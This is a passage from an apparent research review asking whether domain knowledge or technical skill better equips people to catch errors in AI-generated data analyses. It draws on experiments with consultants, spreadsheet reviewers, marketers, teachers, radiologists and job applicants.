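Boston Consulting Group (BCG) ran a larger experiment in spring 2024. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports results for 487 BCG consultants, who each attempted two of three data science tasks, with 90 minutes for each. The researchers randomly chose which consultants could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4. As a benchmark, 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI.

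In the coding task, consultants had to clean and merge two datasets. In the statistics task, they had to deal with a flawed AI-written analysis plan, read plots and work out probabilities. In the prediction task, they had to build a model of football results. The researchers designed all three tasks so that ChatGPT would get them wrong on its own. A consultant who simply accepted its answers would do badly, so these scores are more relevant to catching errors than most measures of task success.

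The regressions of Wiles and colleagues imply the following percentage-point leads over consultants who had never coded. Consultants rated their own coding experience.

| Task | Knew the basics, no AI | Knew the basics, with ChatGPT | Competent coder, no AI | Competent coder, with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | +7 | −6 | +15 | +11 |
| Statistics | +10 | −5 | +24 | +8 |
| Prediction | 0 | +5 | −4 | +14 |

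Without AI, competent coders had their largest lead in statistics, which involved no coding. ChatGPT cut that lead by about two-thirds, mostly because people who had never coded gained so much from it. In prediction, competent coders were ahead only with ChatGPT, although this change was not statistically significant. Knowing only the basics of coding did not consistently help people using ChatGPT.

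Sack, Krayer and colleagues (2024) report in BCG's own account, *GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities*, that among ChatGPT users, competent coders scored 10 to 20 points higher than everyone with less coding experience on all three tasks. They suggest that coding develops an "engineering mindset", the habit of breaking a problem into parts that a person can check and correct. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and consultants who code may simply have more training in statistics. But when Wiles and colleagues accounted for degrees and for experience with prediction and data visualization, competent coders without ChatGPT still led by 21 points in statistics, down from 23. With ChatGPT, the lead was about 6 points.

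That lead comes from a task that mixed finding faults in an AI's plan with other statistical questions, so it doesn't measure error detection alone. The experiment also didn't measure domain knowledge. Sack and colleagues note that most consultants already cleaned data with no-code tools and so knew what a correct result should look like. They consider this knowledge critical because people without it won't notice even obvious errors. The experiment therefore suggests that coding experience helps among people who share this background, but it can't show whether coding experience helps more than the background does.

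The average scores also don't show how many final answers were wrong. The coding task had one correct answer, a list of five customers. Consultants with ChatGPT reached 86% of the data scientists' average score because they received credit for each correct step, but only five of the 167 who submitted work got the whole list right. Wiles and colleagues attribute this to the time limit. Even so, a manager who received a wrong list would have had little chance of noticing the error, since one customer number looks much like another.

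## The view that each kind of knowledge catches its own kind of error

The manager can miss the faulty join, and the programmer can delete the refund filter, so perhaps nobody can say in general which is the better reviewer. On this view, reviewers with domain knowledge find domain errors, those with technical skill find implementation and method errors, and the better reviewer is the one whose knowledge matches the errors in the analysis.

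The view predicts that when people review work containing both kinds of error, those who know the subject will find more of the domain errors, and those with technical skill will find more of the implementation errors. Nobody appears to have tested this with AI-generated analyses, but researchers ran a similar test with spreadsheets in 1993.

### Accountants and spreadsheet experts

Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, credit the 1993 researchers with the first conceptual distinction between classes of spreadsheet error, which separated domain errors from device errors (the spreadsheet term for implementation errors). Their example is depreciation, which spreads an asset's cost over its useful life. Suppose a machine costs 10,000, lasts five years and has no resale value, so it depreciates by 2,000 a year. Someone who charges the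 whole 10,000 to the first year has misunderstood depreciation and made a domain error. It would be a device error if they understood depreciation but pointed the formula at the next machine's cost, 12,000, and got 2,400 a year.

In *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance* (Galletta, Abraham and colleagues, 1993), 30 certified public accountants and 30 MBA students looked for up to two planted errors in each of six spreadsheets. Participants reported their spreadsheet expertise, so the researchers could compare people with accounting expertise, spreadsheet expertise, both or neither. On average, participants found about 55% of the errors, although the errors were simple and conspicuous.

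The accountants found more of the accounting errors, as the view predicts. But the spreadsheet experts were only faster than the novices and did not find more of the formula errors. People with both kinds of expertise found the most errors in the least time. The abstract gives the direction of these differences but not each group's score on each type of error. The accountants' overall lead seems to have been modest, since Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, describes them as catching slightly more errors than the students.

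The experiment supports only half of the view. Knowing accounting helped people find accounting errors, but spreadsheet knowledge had no measurable effect on whether they found spreadsheet errors. If that result held generally, a domain expert would do better on domain errors and no worse on the rest, so there would be no reason to match reviewers to errors.

The result may not hold generally. With 60 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage. If half of them counted as spreadsheet experts, the study had an 80% chance of detecting the true difference only if it was at least about 0.7 standard deviations. The errors may also have been too basic for expertise to help much. Device errors included typing mistakes and references to the wrong cell, and anyone who has used a spreadsheet can see that a total stops one row short if they look. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet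 Errors*, reports that people who inspect every cell catch close to 90% of typing and pointing errors when the formulas are short, but far fewer errors of logic or omission.

### Professionals and students

A third reason for doubt is that people judge their own expertise poorly. Bishop and McDaid (2008) raised this objection in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* and recruited people whose experience they could verify. Thirteen professionals who used spreadsheets at work, eight of them accountants, and 34 second-year accounting and finance students tried to correct 42 planted errors in a three-sheet workbook. Bishop and McDaid adapted the workbook from a 2006 experiment in which Howe and Simkin tested 228 students.

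| Type of error | Planted by Bishop and McDaid | Professionals corrected | Students corrected | Howe and Simkin's students found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, such as a wrong range | 26 | 79% | 63% | 54% |
| Data entry, such as a number stored as text | 8 | 68% | 63% | 72% |
| Violation of a company rule | 4 | 85% | 65% | 60% |
| Clerical, such as a misspelling | 4 | 17% | 11% | 66% |

The professionals led the students by 16 points on formula errors. Bishop and McDaid argue that this lead reflects spreadsheet skill, because the workbook required little knowledge of accounting and the students were studying accounting anyway. If they are right, this result supports the half of the view that the 1993 study did not, namely that technical skill helps people catch technical errors.

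But the professionals had an even larger lead on violations of company rules, such as paying overtime to someone who isn't eligible for it. The instructions stated who was eligible, so finding these errors took no accounting knowledge and little spreadsheet skill. People who check figures for a living may check them more carefully. The 20-point lead is a rough figure because it is based on four rule violations and 13 professionals, but it doesn't suggest that the professionals' advantage was specific to formulas.

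The professionals did worse than the students on one formula. It should have given a warning when spending passed 70,000, the limit stated on the sheet, but the planted error had changed the limit to 7,000. 38% of the professionals fixed the error, compared with 58% of the students. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the formula's logic so easily that they didn't look closely at the number.

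People's success at correcting errors seems to have depended heavily on how much of the workbook they inspected. Across 44 participants, the number of cells inspected accounted for 64% of the variation in the number of errors corrected. This figure overstates the benefit of inspection, because correcting an error meant editing the cell, and the researchers counted every edited cell as inspected. Still, even a skilled reviewer will miss errors in cells they don't inspect.

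Other spreadsheet experiments offer the view little support. Howe and Simkin looked for personal characteristics that predicted who would find each type of error and, according to Powell and colleagues, found no significant ones. Their participants were all students, so they may not have differed enough in either kind of knowledge. In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues, 1996), 113 MBA students searched for eight errors. Those who could see the formulas did no better than those who saw only the numbers, and both groups found about half. This counts against the expectation that a procedure check exposes device errors, though it may show only that MBA students made little use of the formulas.

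Practice at finding errors may matter separately from both kinds of knowledge. In *Effects of error factors and prior incremental practice on spreadsheet error detection* (Teo and Lee-Partridge, 2001), participants checked spreadsheets that required no specialist subject knowledge. Their success depended on the type of error, how prominent it was, and whether they had practised. Practice helped more with errors of logic and omission than with typing errors. Accountants who audit other people's work and programmers who review colleagues' code both get such practice, so it is hard to attribute their success to what they know.

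### Which domain, and which task

Even where domain knowledge helps, it may need to match the task more closely than the word "domain" suggests. Vera-Muñoz, Kinney and Bonner (2001), in *The Effects of Domain Experience and Task Presentation Format*, gave experienced accountants a case in which a client had to decide when to sell an investment. The accountants first had to recognize that the decision depended on future cash flows, not reported earnings, and then list the opportunity costs, meaning what the client would give up by choosing one date over another.

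People with more experience in either public accounting (mostly auditing companies' past results) or management accounting (supporting decisions inside a company) were more likely to frame the problem correctly. But only management accounting experience helped people identify the opportunity costs, and only if they had framed the problem correctly. The experiment measured how people built an analysis, not whether they found mistakes in one. If reviewing works similarly, an experienced accountant might recognise that an analysis answers the wrong question but not notice which costs are missing from it. Similarly, the retailer's finance director may know how refunds work but not how the warehouse records a split shipment.

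Knowledge that prevents errors may also differ from knowledge that finds them. *The Wall and The Ball* (2008) compared spreadsheet tasks that required understanding a subject with tasks that did not, and concluded that domain knowledge influences the errors people make. *Hitting the Wall* (Panko, 1996) cites an earlier experiment in which accounting and finance students made errors in 3.1% of cells and general business students in 5.5%. These results concern people who build spreadsheets themselves. When an AI tool builds the analysis, the user's knowledge can prevent an error only if the user puts it into the request.

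### How the mix of errors decides the answer

Suppose that each kind of knowledge does have an advantage on its own kind of error. Which reviewer catches more then depends on the mix. In the following invented example, a domain expert catches 60% of domain errors and 20% of implementation errors, while a technical reviewer catches 30% and 50%. If *d* is the share of errors that are domain errors, their detection rates are

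domain expert: 0.60*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*)

technical reviewer: 0.30*d* + 0.50(1 − *d*).

| Domain errors as a share of all errors | Domain expert catches | Technical reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 46% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 70% | 48% | 36% |

They tie when half the errors are domain errors, because their advantages are equal, at 30 points each. More generally, if the domain expert leads by *a* points on domain errors and the technical reviewer leads by *b* points on implementation errors, they tie when

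*d* = *b* / (*a* + *b*).

The result depends heavily on *b*, which measures the disputed half of the view. Suppose *a* is still 30 points. If technical skill gives no advantage, as the 1993 experiment suggests, *b* is zero and the domain expert catches more errors whenever there are any domain errors. If *b* is 16 points, the professionals' lead on formula errors in Bishop and McDaid's experiment, the two reviewers tie when about 35% of errors are domain errors. Neither experiment estimated *b* for people reviewing code, where it could be much larger than 30 points.

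The answer can also change if some errors do more harm than others. Suppose only 20% of errors are domain errors, but each does four times as much harm as an implementation error. Domain errors then account for half the total harm, and the two reviewers prevent equal amounts of harm even though the technical reviewer catches far more errors. This calculation leaves out false alarms, which would change the answer again.

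A reviewer needs to catch the errors that remain after the author has checked the work, and the mix of these may differ greatly from the mix the author made. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) describes a 1984 study by Allwood of students solving mathematical problems. Execution errors, such as getting a sum wrong, made up about 60% of the 327 errors the students made. But the students noticed 83% of these as they worked, so execution errors made up only 29% of the errors that remained. Skipped steps were 9% of the errors made but also 29% of those that remained, because the students noticed none of them. An AI tool that reruns its failed queries filters its own errors in much the same way, so a count of everything that goes wrong while it works would be a poor guide to what a reviewer needs to know.

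Even a count of the remaining errors may be unreliable, because researchers often can't tell which kind an error is. Powell and colleagues give the example of a long financial formula that returns the wrong result. The person who wrote it may have misunderstood the problem, lacked the financial knowledge, or mistyped something, and the finished formula may look the same in each case. The retailer's missing refund filter is just as ambiguous. If the tool lacked the information that refunded orders stay in the table, leaving out the filter was a domain error. If its plan excluded those orders but its code didn't, it made an implementation error. The revenue figure is 10.5 million either way, and the reviewer needs the same knowledge to find the mistake. Classifying errors by what it takes to notice them would therefore be more useful for choosing a reviewer than classifying them by cause.

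### Errors that need both kinds of knowledge

Some errors take both kinds of knowledge to catch. One formula in Bishop and McDaid's workbook should have taken the annual office expenses from another sheet, but it pointed to the wrong cell and multiplied the value by four, as if turning a quarterly figure into an annual one. Of the professionals, 38% corrected the formula, and another 46% noticed a problem but fixed it incorrectly. About two-thirds of that second group fixed the reference but left the multiplication in place, which made the annual expenses four times too high. Anyone who could follow a reference could find the wrong cell, but recognizing the multiplication as an error also required knowing that the figure on the other sheet already covered a full year.

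A person with both kinds of knowledge is especially valuable for catching errors like this. In another invented example, a reviewer can find an error only by following a step in the code and also knowing that the step is wrong for this business. A domain expert has a 20% chance of following the step and a 90% chance of knowing that it's wrong, and a technical reviewer has the reverse. If the two chances are independent, each finds the error 18% of the time (0.2 × 0.9). The two specialists, working separately, would find it about 33% of the time between them, while someone with a 90% chance of both would find it 81% of the time. The 1993 result, in which people with both kinds of expertise found the most errors, is consistent with this, but it would also fit a simpler account in which each kind of expertise adds a little.

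Persuading others that an error exists can also take both kinds of knowledge. Panko and Halverson watched students build spreadsheets in teams and saw members give correct warnings that the others ignored. They called these Cassandra errors, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. In *Hitting the Wall*, Panko attributes the high rate of such errors partly to the students' lack of accounting knowledge. The retailer's manager could be ignored in the same way if she says that revenue looks too high and an analyst shows her a query that runs perfectly. To convince him, she would have to mention the refunds, unless he knew enough to look for them himself.

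The matching view also doesn't easily account for errors that take neither kind of knowledge to catch. In the main task of the same paper, 72 students built spreadsheets to price a wall. Panko had designed the task to need almost no specialist knowledge, yet 27 of the spreadsheets contained errors. The most common mistake was forgetting that each crew had two workers, which accounted for 11 of the 30 errors. It lowers the price of a brick wall from the correct $1,373 to about $998, which still looks like a reasonable bid. A builder might have noticed the mistake sooner, but so might anyone who reread the instructions. When 19 of the students with faulty spreadsheets checked their own work, only three found and fixed what was wrong.

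### From small spreadsheets to AI-written code

The claim that technical skill catches implementation errors may hold up better for AI-written code than it did for spreadsheets. The spreadsheet novices in 1993 could presumably read a formula that adds two cells, but a self-service user may not be able to read any of a 180-line SQL query. Extra technical skill may add little when every reviewer can follow the steps to some extent, but it could add a great deal when only one reviewer can. Implementation errors in code also include subtler mistakes than mistyped numbers, such as the faulty join. Yan and colleagues' automated checks worked much better against faulty transformations of data than against the wrong choice of data, which is roughly what the view predicts for a reviewer with technical skill but no knowledge of the business.

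Domain knowledge could lose some of its advantage with AI-generated analyses. Accounting has published rules that every CPA learns, so the accountants in 1993 could apply their training to spreadsheets they had never seen. But only a few employees may know how a retailer defines revenue, and an outside expert on retail would have to ask. The domain expert also has to find out what the AI tool did. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) distinguishes errors in planning a formula from errors in entering it, and notes that planning errors are less likely to leave a trace in the spreadsheet. For example, a spreadsheet has no cell for a cost that nobody thought of, and a query that ignores refunds has no line about refunds for a reader to question.

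Someone who can't read SQL might learn of such a choice from an AI tool's written explanation, whereas people in the spreadsheet experiments had only labels, numbers and sometimes formulas to work from. But the explanation may not match the code, and checking whether it does takes technical skill.

The reviewers in these experiments also had favourable conditions. They knew they were looking for errors, whereas a manager who asks for quarterly revenue is trying to get a number for a meeting. Panko notes that the spreadsheets in both of Galletta's experiments were well designed and easy to read. The experiments also didn't test method errors, the other kind that technical skill is supposed to catch. For example, no reviewer had to notice that advertising and sales both rise before Christmas. A retail manager with ten years' experience might notice this even if a good programmer with no statistical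 training missed it.

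## The view that neither kind of knowledge is enough

Some people think neither domain knowledge nor technical skill makes a reviewer reliable, because the main problem is that reviewers often don't apply the knowledge they have. A retail manager with ten years' experience knows that people buy more before Christmas, but she may not think of Christmas when an AI tool credits the extra sales to advertising. Similarly, a programmer who could explain exactly what a faulty join does may skim past one.

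### Marketing professionals reviewing an AI's work

The closest evidence comes from two surveys by Virk and Liu. For the first, they recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development, used marketing data at least monthly, and had no professional experience in programming or data science. Participants judged eight analyses of 27 weeks of data from a hypothetical TV company. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model, had written the code and described its methods and results in words. Participants saw only these descriptions, which the researchers had corrected wherever they didn't match the code.

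The researchers also did a great deal to make participants suspicious. Every task included a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's methods in their own words. They earned $8, and the three who did best earned another $6.

| Task for the AI | Example of a flaw | Knowledge involved |
|---|---|---|
| Explain sudden peaks in sales | Ignored holidays | Marketing |
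| Find the settings that maximise sales | "Optimised" a competitor's online advertising, which the company can't control | Marketing |
| Estimate the gain from the best price between $800 and $1,200 | Tried only $1,000 | Data analysis, or just careful thought |
| Choose the model that best predicts sales | Reported accuracy in a form that is hard to interpret | Data analysis, or just careful thought |
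| Explain how discounts affect sales | Ignored diminishing returns | Marketing and data analysis |

Participants didn't consistently find any of the flaws. Only one person noticed many of them, and everyone missed some that could have led to bad decisions. Most didn't object when the AI ignored seasonality in explaining the peaks in sales, although anyone in marketing knows that holidays affect sales. The data covered barely half a year, too little to show a yearly pattern, so participants had to know about seasonality already to catch the error.

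Nobody questioned the AI's decision to keep advertising and other factors within their historical range when it looked for ways to maximise sales. Virk and Liu count this as a failure of critical thinking, since a company can obviously spend more than it has before. But a statistician might defend the limit. In the preceding task the AI had preferred a random forest, which predicts by averaging past outcomes and so can't forecast sales higher than any in its data. The missed holidays are therefore better evidence that people didn't use what they knew.

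Of the flaws that participants identified, 72.2% involved technical content, 33.3% involved marketing content, and 40.7% took neither kind of expertise to recognise, with some overlap between categories. These are shares of the flaws found, which depend on what there was to find, so they don't show that marketing people are better at finding technical flaws than marketing flaws. Virk and Liu list one example flaw for each of the eight tasks, and six of them, or 75%, involve technical content. If the other flaws were similar, participants found many technical flaws because those flaws were common. Five of the eight examples involve marketing content, so participants may have found fewer marketing flaws than we'd expect, but eight hand-picked examples can't establish this.

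Some of the participants' objections were wrong. One manager wanted to use more of the data for testing the model than for building it, the reverse of normal practice. Every analysis contained at least one flaw, so the survey couldn't measure how often participants would have objected to a sound one.

### Separate steps and alternative methods

Virk and Liu suspected that readers had trouble seeing the AI's decisions in a paragraph of text, and accepted them because they couldn't think of alternatives. In the second survey, 18 new participants read answers laid out in separate steps. For half the tasks, each step came with two plausible alternatives.

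Separating the steps clearly helped participants notice only one flaw, the pricing analysis that tried a single price. Eight of nine participants noticed it in the second survey, compared with five of ten in the first. If the layout made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in seven. The AI had also written new answers for the second survey, so the layout wasn't the only thing that changed.

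When the pricing analysis also came with alternatives, only four of nine participants noticed the flaw. On that task and two others, participants found more flaws with the steps alone. On four other tasks, they found the most with alternatives, even though the alternatives didn't point to those flaws. Perhaps reading alternatives made people think harder in general, but the samples are too small to tell.

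Some participants recognised when an alternative was better than the AI's choice and others didn't, but their success was unrelated to their professional experience or the time they spent. This is weak evidence against domain knowledge, since people with more experience should have done better if knowing marketing helped. But many of the alternatives were technical, such as a different measure of prediction error, and years in marketing don't teach people to choose between those. With 18 people, the survey could also have missed a weak or moderate relationship.

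### What the surveys leave open

Even a flaw that all ten people in the first survey missed could have a true detection rate as high as 26%, because at that rate ten people would all miss it about 5% of the time. A larger problem is that Virk and Liu had no comparison group of people with technical skill or people without marketing knowledge. Their participants missed many flaws, but programmers or people who knew nothing about marketing might have missed more or fewer.

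A later study included people with technical skill. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals, from designers to data scientists, 30 minutes to work with an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees would leave a company. The data didn't record who had left, a fact stated in the instructions. Without intervention, the agent makes up a label from some of the columns and then predicts the label from those same columns. For example, it might mark everyone with few meetings as likely to leave, and then find that few meetings predict leaving. The model appears to be right at least 90% of the time, but its results provide no information about real departures.

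Eleven of the 15 submitted notebooks with a trained model contained this flaw, even though the participants had read the fact that exposes it. Participants with more data science expertise more often questioned assumptions and examined the agent's output, while novices more often copied and delegated. So technical skill seems to have changed how people checked. The time limit probably increased the number of flawed notebooks, since job applicants had been given days for the same task. These notebooks were also the participants' own AI-assisted work, which they may not have reviewed at all.

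The AI model in Virk and Liu's surveys is now old, and today's models make fewer mistakes of this kind. *DataSage* (2025) describes a later agent with the same blind spot, which misread a drop in commercial activity because it didn't connect the date with the Chinese Spring Festival. The surveys are more useful as evidence of whether people notice mistakes, and were never a good guide to how often AI makes them. The mistakes that better models still make may be harder to see.

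The use of a hypothetical company matters most for the case for domain knowledge, because nobody could know the company's normal weekly sales. Nobody could therefore recognise a figure as far too high, which was the manager's greatest advantage. The surveys tested knowledge of how marketing works, not knowledge of one's own figures. One analysis reported a mean squared error of about 134 million. The square root, about 11,600, is a rough measure of the model's typical error in weekly sales. An error of that size would be a reason to reject the model if the company usually sold 20,000 a week, but a very good result if it sold two million.

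People at work can also check an analysis against more than a written description. In *Vibe Analysis* (2026), 18 data visualization practitioners explained how they verify AI output. Eight looked for visible errors, which one called "the sniff test". Five spot-checked individual values, and five compared summary statistics such as the minimum and maximum with the source data. Only two read through the code. Virk and Liu themselves say that people might catch more errors in their usual work or their own area of marketing.

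### Teachers with the answers in front of them

Knowledge can go unused even when the right answer is easy to work out. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's exercise in their own subject. A checklist marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved 8 out of 10, and others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved 2. Both already had a grade of 5, which was too harsh for the first and too lenient for the second. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the grade came from either a colleague or an AI system, and then asked what grade the teacher would give.

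| Existing grade | Fair grade | Average distance from fair grade, "colleague" | Average distance from fair grade, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

A teacher who accepted the 5 would be 3 points from the fair grade. When the grade was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair grade if they thought it came from AI. The raw difference was 0.20 points, or about 14%. After Goulas and colleagues adjusted for teachers' subjects, counties and personal characteristics, it was 0.30 points, or 22%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.50.

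The AI label made no statistically significant difference for lenient grades. The interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so an effect as large as the one for harsh grades remains possible. When the researchers analysed both groups together, however, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient grades.

Teachers left much of the error in place whether it came from a colleague or AI, and the label's effect was small by comparison. On average, they removed about half of the harsh error (54% when it came from a colleague and 47% from AI) and less than 40% of the lenient one. These averages may combine teachers who corrected the grade fully with others who left it alone. Some teachers may also have had their own reasons to disagree with the checklist's arithmetic.

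The comparison is limited because grading differs from data analysis. The teachers had a checklist showing which answers were correct, so they needed almost no subject knowledge. Goulas and colleagues designed it that way to isolate people's reluctance to overrule an AI. The retailer's manager has no such checklist, and her difficulty is noticing the error. A grade is also partly a matter of judgement, so a teacher can reasonably settle on 6 or 7. A manager who suspects that revenue was 10.0 million and not 13.5 million wouldn't report a figure in between. The experiment shows that an expert can have everything needed to correct an error and still correct only part of it, but it doesn't measure how often a manager would miss one.

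### Why people don't use what they know

Virk and Liu think their participants had trouble applying what they knew in an unfamiliar technical setting. A marketing director who would probably object to the sentence "we will never advertise more than we already have" might read past a statement that the AI had constrained the drivers to their historical ranges. Some participants also showed little interest in methods and wanted graphs and concrete results. If the unfamiliar setting caused the trouble, programmers should find it easier to apply their knowledge when reviewing code, which is familiar to them.

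But people also overlook contradictions in very simple material. Asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people answer "two", including many who know that it was Noah. In four experiments with 914 people, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, made such questions multiple-choice, always with an option to say that the question was faulty, and warned participants that some questions were impossible to answer. In one experiment, which later checked who knew the relevant facts, participants fell for the trick 52% of the time even when they knew the right name. Offering up to €12 for correct answers reduced such mistakes by only 16%, much as a bonus didn't make Virk and Liu's participants reliable. A common explanation is that people accept a sentence when it roughly matches what they remember, and Moses is close enough to Noah. People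 may accept an explanation of peak sales that mentions prices and promotions for the same reason.

Specialists can also struggle in their own fields. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had PhD-level specialists check claims in AI-written research reports on questions the specialists had chosen. Some claims were hidden tests with known answers, and full pay depended on passing them. The specialists judged 60.8% of these correctly. After four rounds in which AI systems challenged earlier verdicts and the specialists decided who was right, accuracy rose to 90.9%. Part of that gain must have come from evidence the AI systems found, but the result suggests that experts do better when someone points to a specific possible error.

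Omissions are especially hard to notice. Virk and Liu's participants more often objected to something the AI had done wrong than to something it had left out, and nobody named the variables it should have added to its sales model. In *Fault Trees* by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978, reprinted 2012), people judged a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. When the researchers removed some of the reasons, people should have assigned more of the failures to "all other problems", but they hardly noticed the gap. This was true of experienced garage mechanics as well as students. One possible reason, given by Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher in *The illusion of information adequacy* (2024), is that people rarely ask what information they lack and so assume they have enough. AI reviewers also struggled with omissions in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which tested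 every system on ten papers with 100 planted errors.

People may also defer to the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Accuracy fell from 82.3% when the suggestion was correct to 45.5% when it was wrong among very experienced radiologists, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The radiologists may have rated some mammograms correctly only because they followed a correct suggestion, so these falls may overstate how much knowledge went unused.

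Deference isn't universal, though. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. What people say about AI is also a poor guide to whether they defer to it. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that the Greek teachers had rated AI as less competent, fair and accountable than a colleague, yet deferred to it more when it was harsh. The researchers attribute this to harshness making the AI seem competent, but that is hard to reconcile with those ratings, which teachers gave only after choosing a grade.

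### Knowledge that often fails can still help

Knowledge can still make a large difference. Suppose each error can be caught only by someone who thinks of a particular fact about the business. The manager knows 90% of these facts and an outsider knows 10%, and each has a 40% chance of thinking of a fact they know when it is relevant. The manager would catch 36% of the errors, which is well under half but nine times the outsider's 4%.

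Several of the studies that found lapses also found that expertise reduced them. The very experienced radiologists resisted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced ones. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast-cancer decisions, the odds of following the AI uncritically were about 90% lower among doctors with more training, though only 20 took part. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) returned to the diagrams with missing causes and found that people who knew more about the subject adjusted better for what was missing than people who knew less, though still not fully. The Moses illusion is also weaker among experts, according to Speckmann and Unkelbach, who cite *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* by Cantor and Marsh (2017).

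Doctors who check AI-written notes of their own consultations may be the nearest match for a manager who knows her own figures, because they can compare the note with what they remember. *For the record*, a review of AI note-writing tools, reports that human editing cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, but it warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

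In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) counted false alarms as well as detections. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos and then saw an AI's scores, some of which the researchers had changed to be wrong by at least two points on a five-point scale. The reviewers knew the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores, which gives a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

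The reviewers missed most of the planted errors, but their objections still helped identify wrong scores. If 20 of every 100 scores were wrong, the reviewers would object to about nine of the wrong ones and eight of the right ones. A score they objected to would be wrong about half the time, and a score they accepted about 13% of the time. It is less clear how much they relied on their teaching experience, because Dong and colleagues had kept only errors that a person could confirm from the video itself.

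## Whether expectations reveal errors or hide them

A reviewer who isn't using what she knows may only need a reminder, and a surprising result can provide one. A manager who expects revenue of 10.0 million and sees 13.5 million has a reason to ask how the tool calculated that figure. If the tool reports 10.0 million, she has no such reason, even when the figure is wrong.

If the retailer has a terrible quarter with true revenue of only 7.4 million, and the faulty join again adds 35%, the tool reports 10.0 million and the manager is relieved. If an analyst then repairs the join, the manager may well think 7.4 million is the mistake. Her expectations come from ordinary quarters, so they are least reliable when something has changed, which is also when she most needs the right figure.

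People who favour domain knowledge can reply that nobody would find 13.5 million odd without an expectation. Sceptics worry that people examine the results they didn't expect and accept the rest, so the errors that survive tend to match what people already believed.

### Checking only what looks wrong

Many people say they check AI output selectively. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of people who use language models for various purposes, 51% of participants said they verified some answers but not others, 38% said they always verified, and 11% said they never did. One participant verified answers only if they "seem wrong or unclear to me". Among the researchers surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues, one accepted AI-written code after confirming that its output "was what I expected". *Inside Out* (2025) describes a similar habit among experienced data analysts,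 who revisit their assumptions when a result differs from what they expected.

Checking only the analyses that look surprising can be a sensible use of time. Suppose 20 of 100 analyses are wrong, and 14 of the wrong ones and four of the correct ones look surprising. Someone who checks those 18 thoroughly finds 14 errors. Checking the other 82 would find only six more, or about one for every 14 analyses checked.

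But those six errors can do lasting damage, because people use the figures they accept to decide what is normal. If the faulty join had added 35% to every quarter since the manager arrived, she would expect about 13.5 million, and the correct figure would look like a sharp drop in sales.

### A job test with a hidden error

The calculation above assumes that a surprised reviewer goes on to find the error. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, tested how often that happens. They built an experiment into a data task for applicants for World Bank research posts in 2024 and 2025, and 1,036 of them agreed to share their answers.

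Applicants first saw the results of six real trials of programmes that matched teaching to pupils' level. All six had raised test scores, by 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations. Applicants then guessed the effect of a similar but fictitious programme, and more than 87% chose a value in that range. The researchers had in effect given almost everyone the same prior expectation, regardless of what they knew about schools.

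Next, applicants received data from 480 schools in each of two states and estimated the programme's effect in one state and then the other. In the data dictionary, a test score of 99 meant the score was missing. Anyone who left the 99s in was treating them as real scores, even though the question gave the range as −6 to 6. Even a few such values can distort the result. If missing scores were only 0.15 percentage points more common in schools with the programme, counting each as 99 would raise the estimated effect by about 0.15.

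The programme had almost no effect in either state once the 99s were removed. With the 99s left in, one state showed an effect of about +0.15, as applicants expected, and the other showed about −0.16. The researchers randomly chose which result each applicant saw first. All applicants could revise their answers at the end, so the order didn't disadvantage anyone in recruitment, but the experiment used their original answers.

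Applicants saw the two results in different orders, which makes it possible to distinguish four types of applicant. The table shows when each type would catch the error and its approximate share of the 788 applicants in the main analysis. All 788 had shown that they could run a regression.

| Applicant catches the error | If the expected result comes first | If the surprising result comes first | Share |
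|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the result | In the first state | In the first state | 7.8% |
| Only when the result is surprising | In the second state | In the first state | 1.4% |
| Only when the two states' results conflict | In the second state | In the second state | 0.5% |
| Never | Never | Never | 90% |

The experiment gives two estimates of how many people need a surprising result to catch the error. In the first state, a surprising result raised detection by 1.0 percentage point from 7.8%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.61). The second estimate uses people who caught the error only in the second state. If some people need a surprise, this should be more common in the group that saw the expected result first, and it was, by 1.5 points. Combining the two estimates gives 1.4 points, a relative increase of 18% (p = 0.051).

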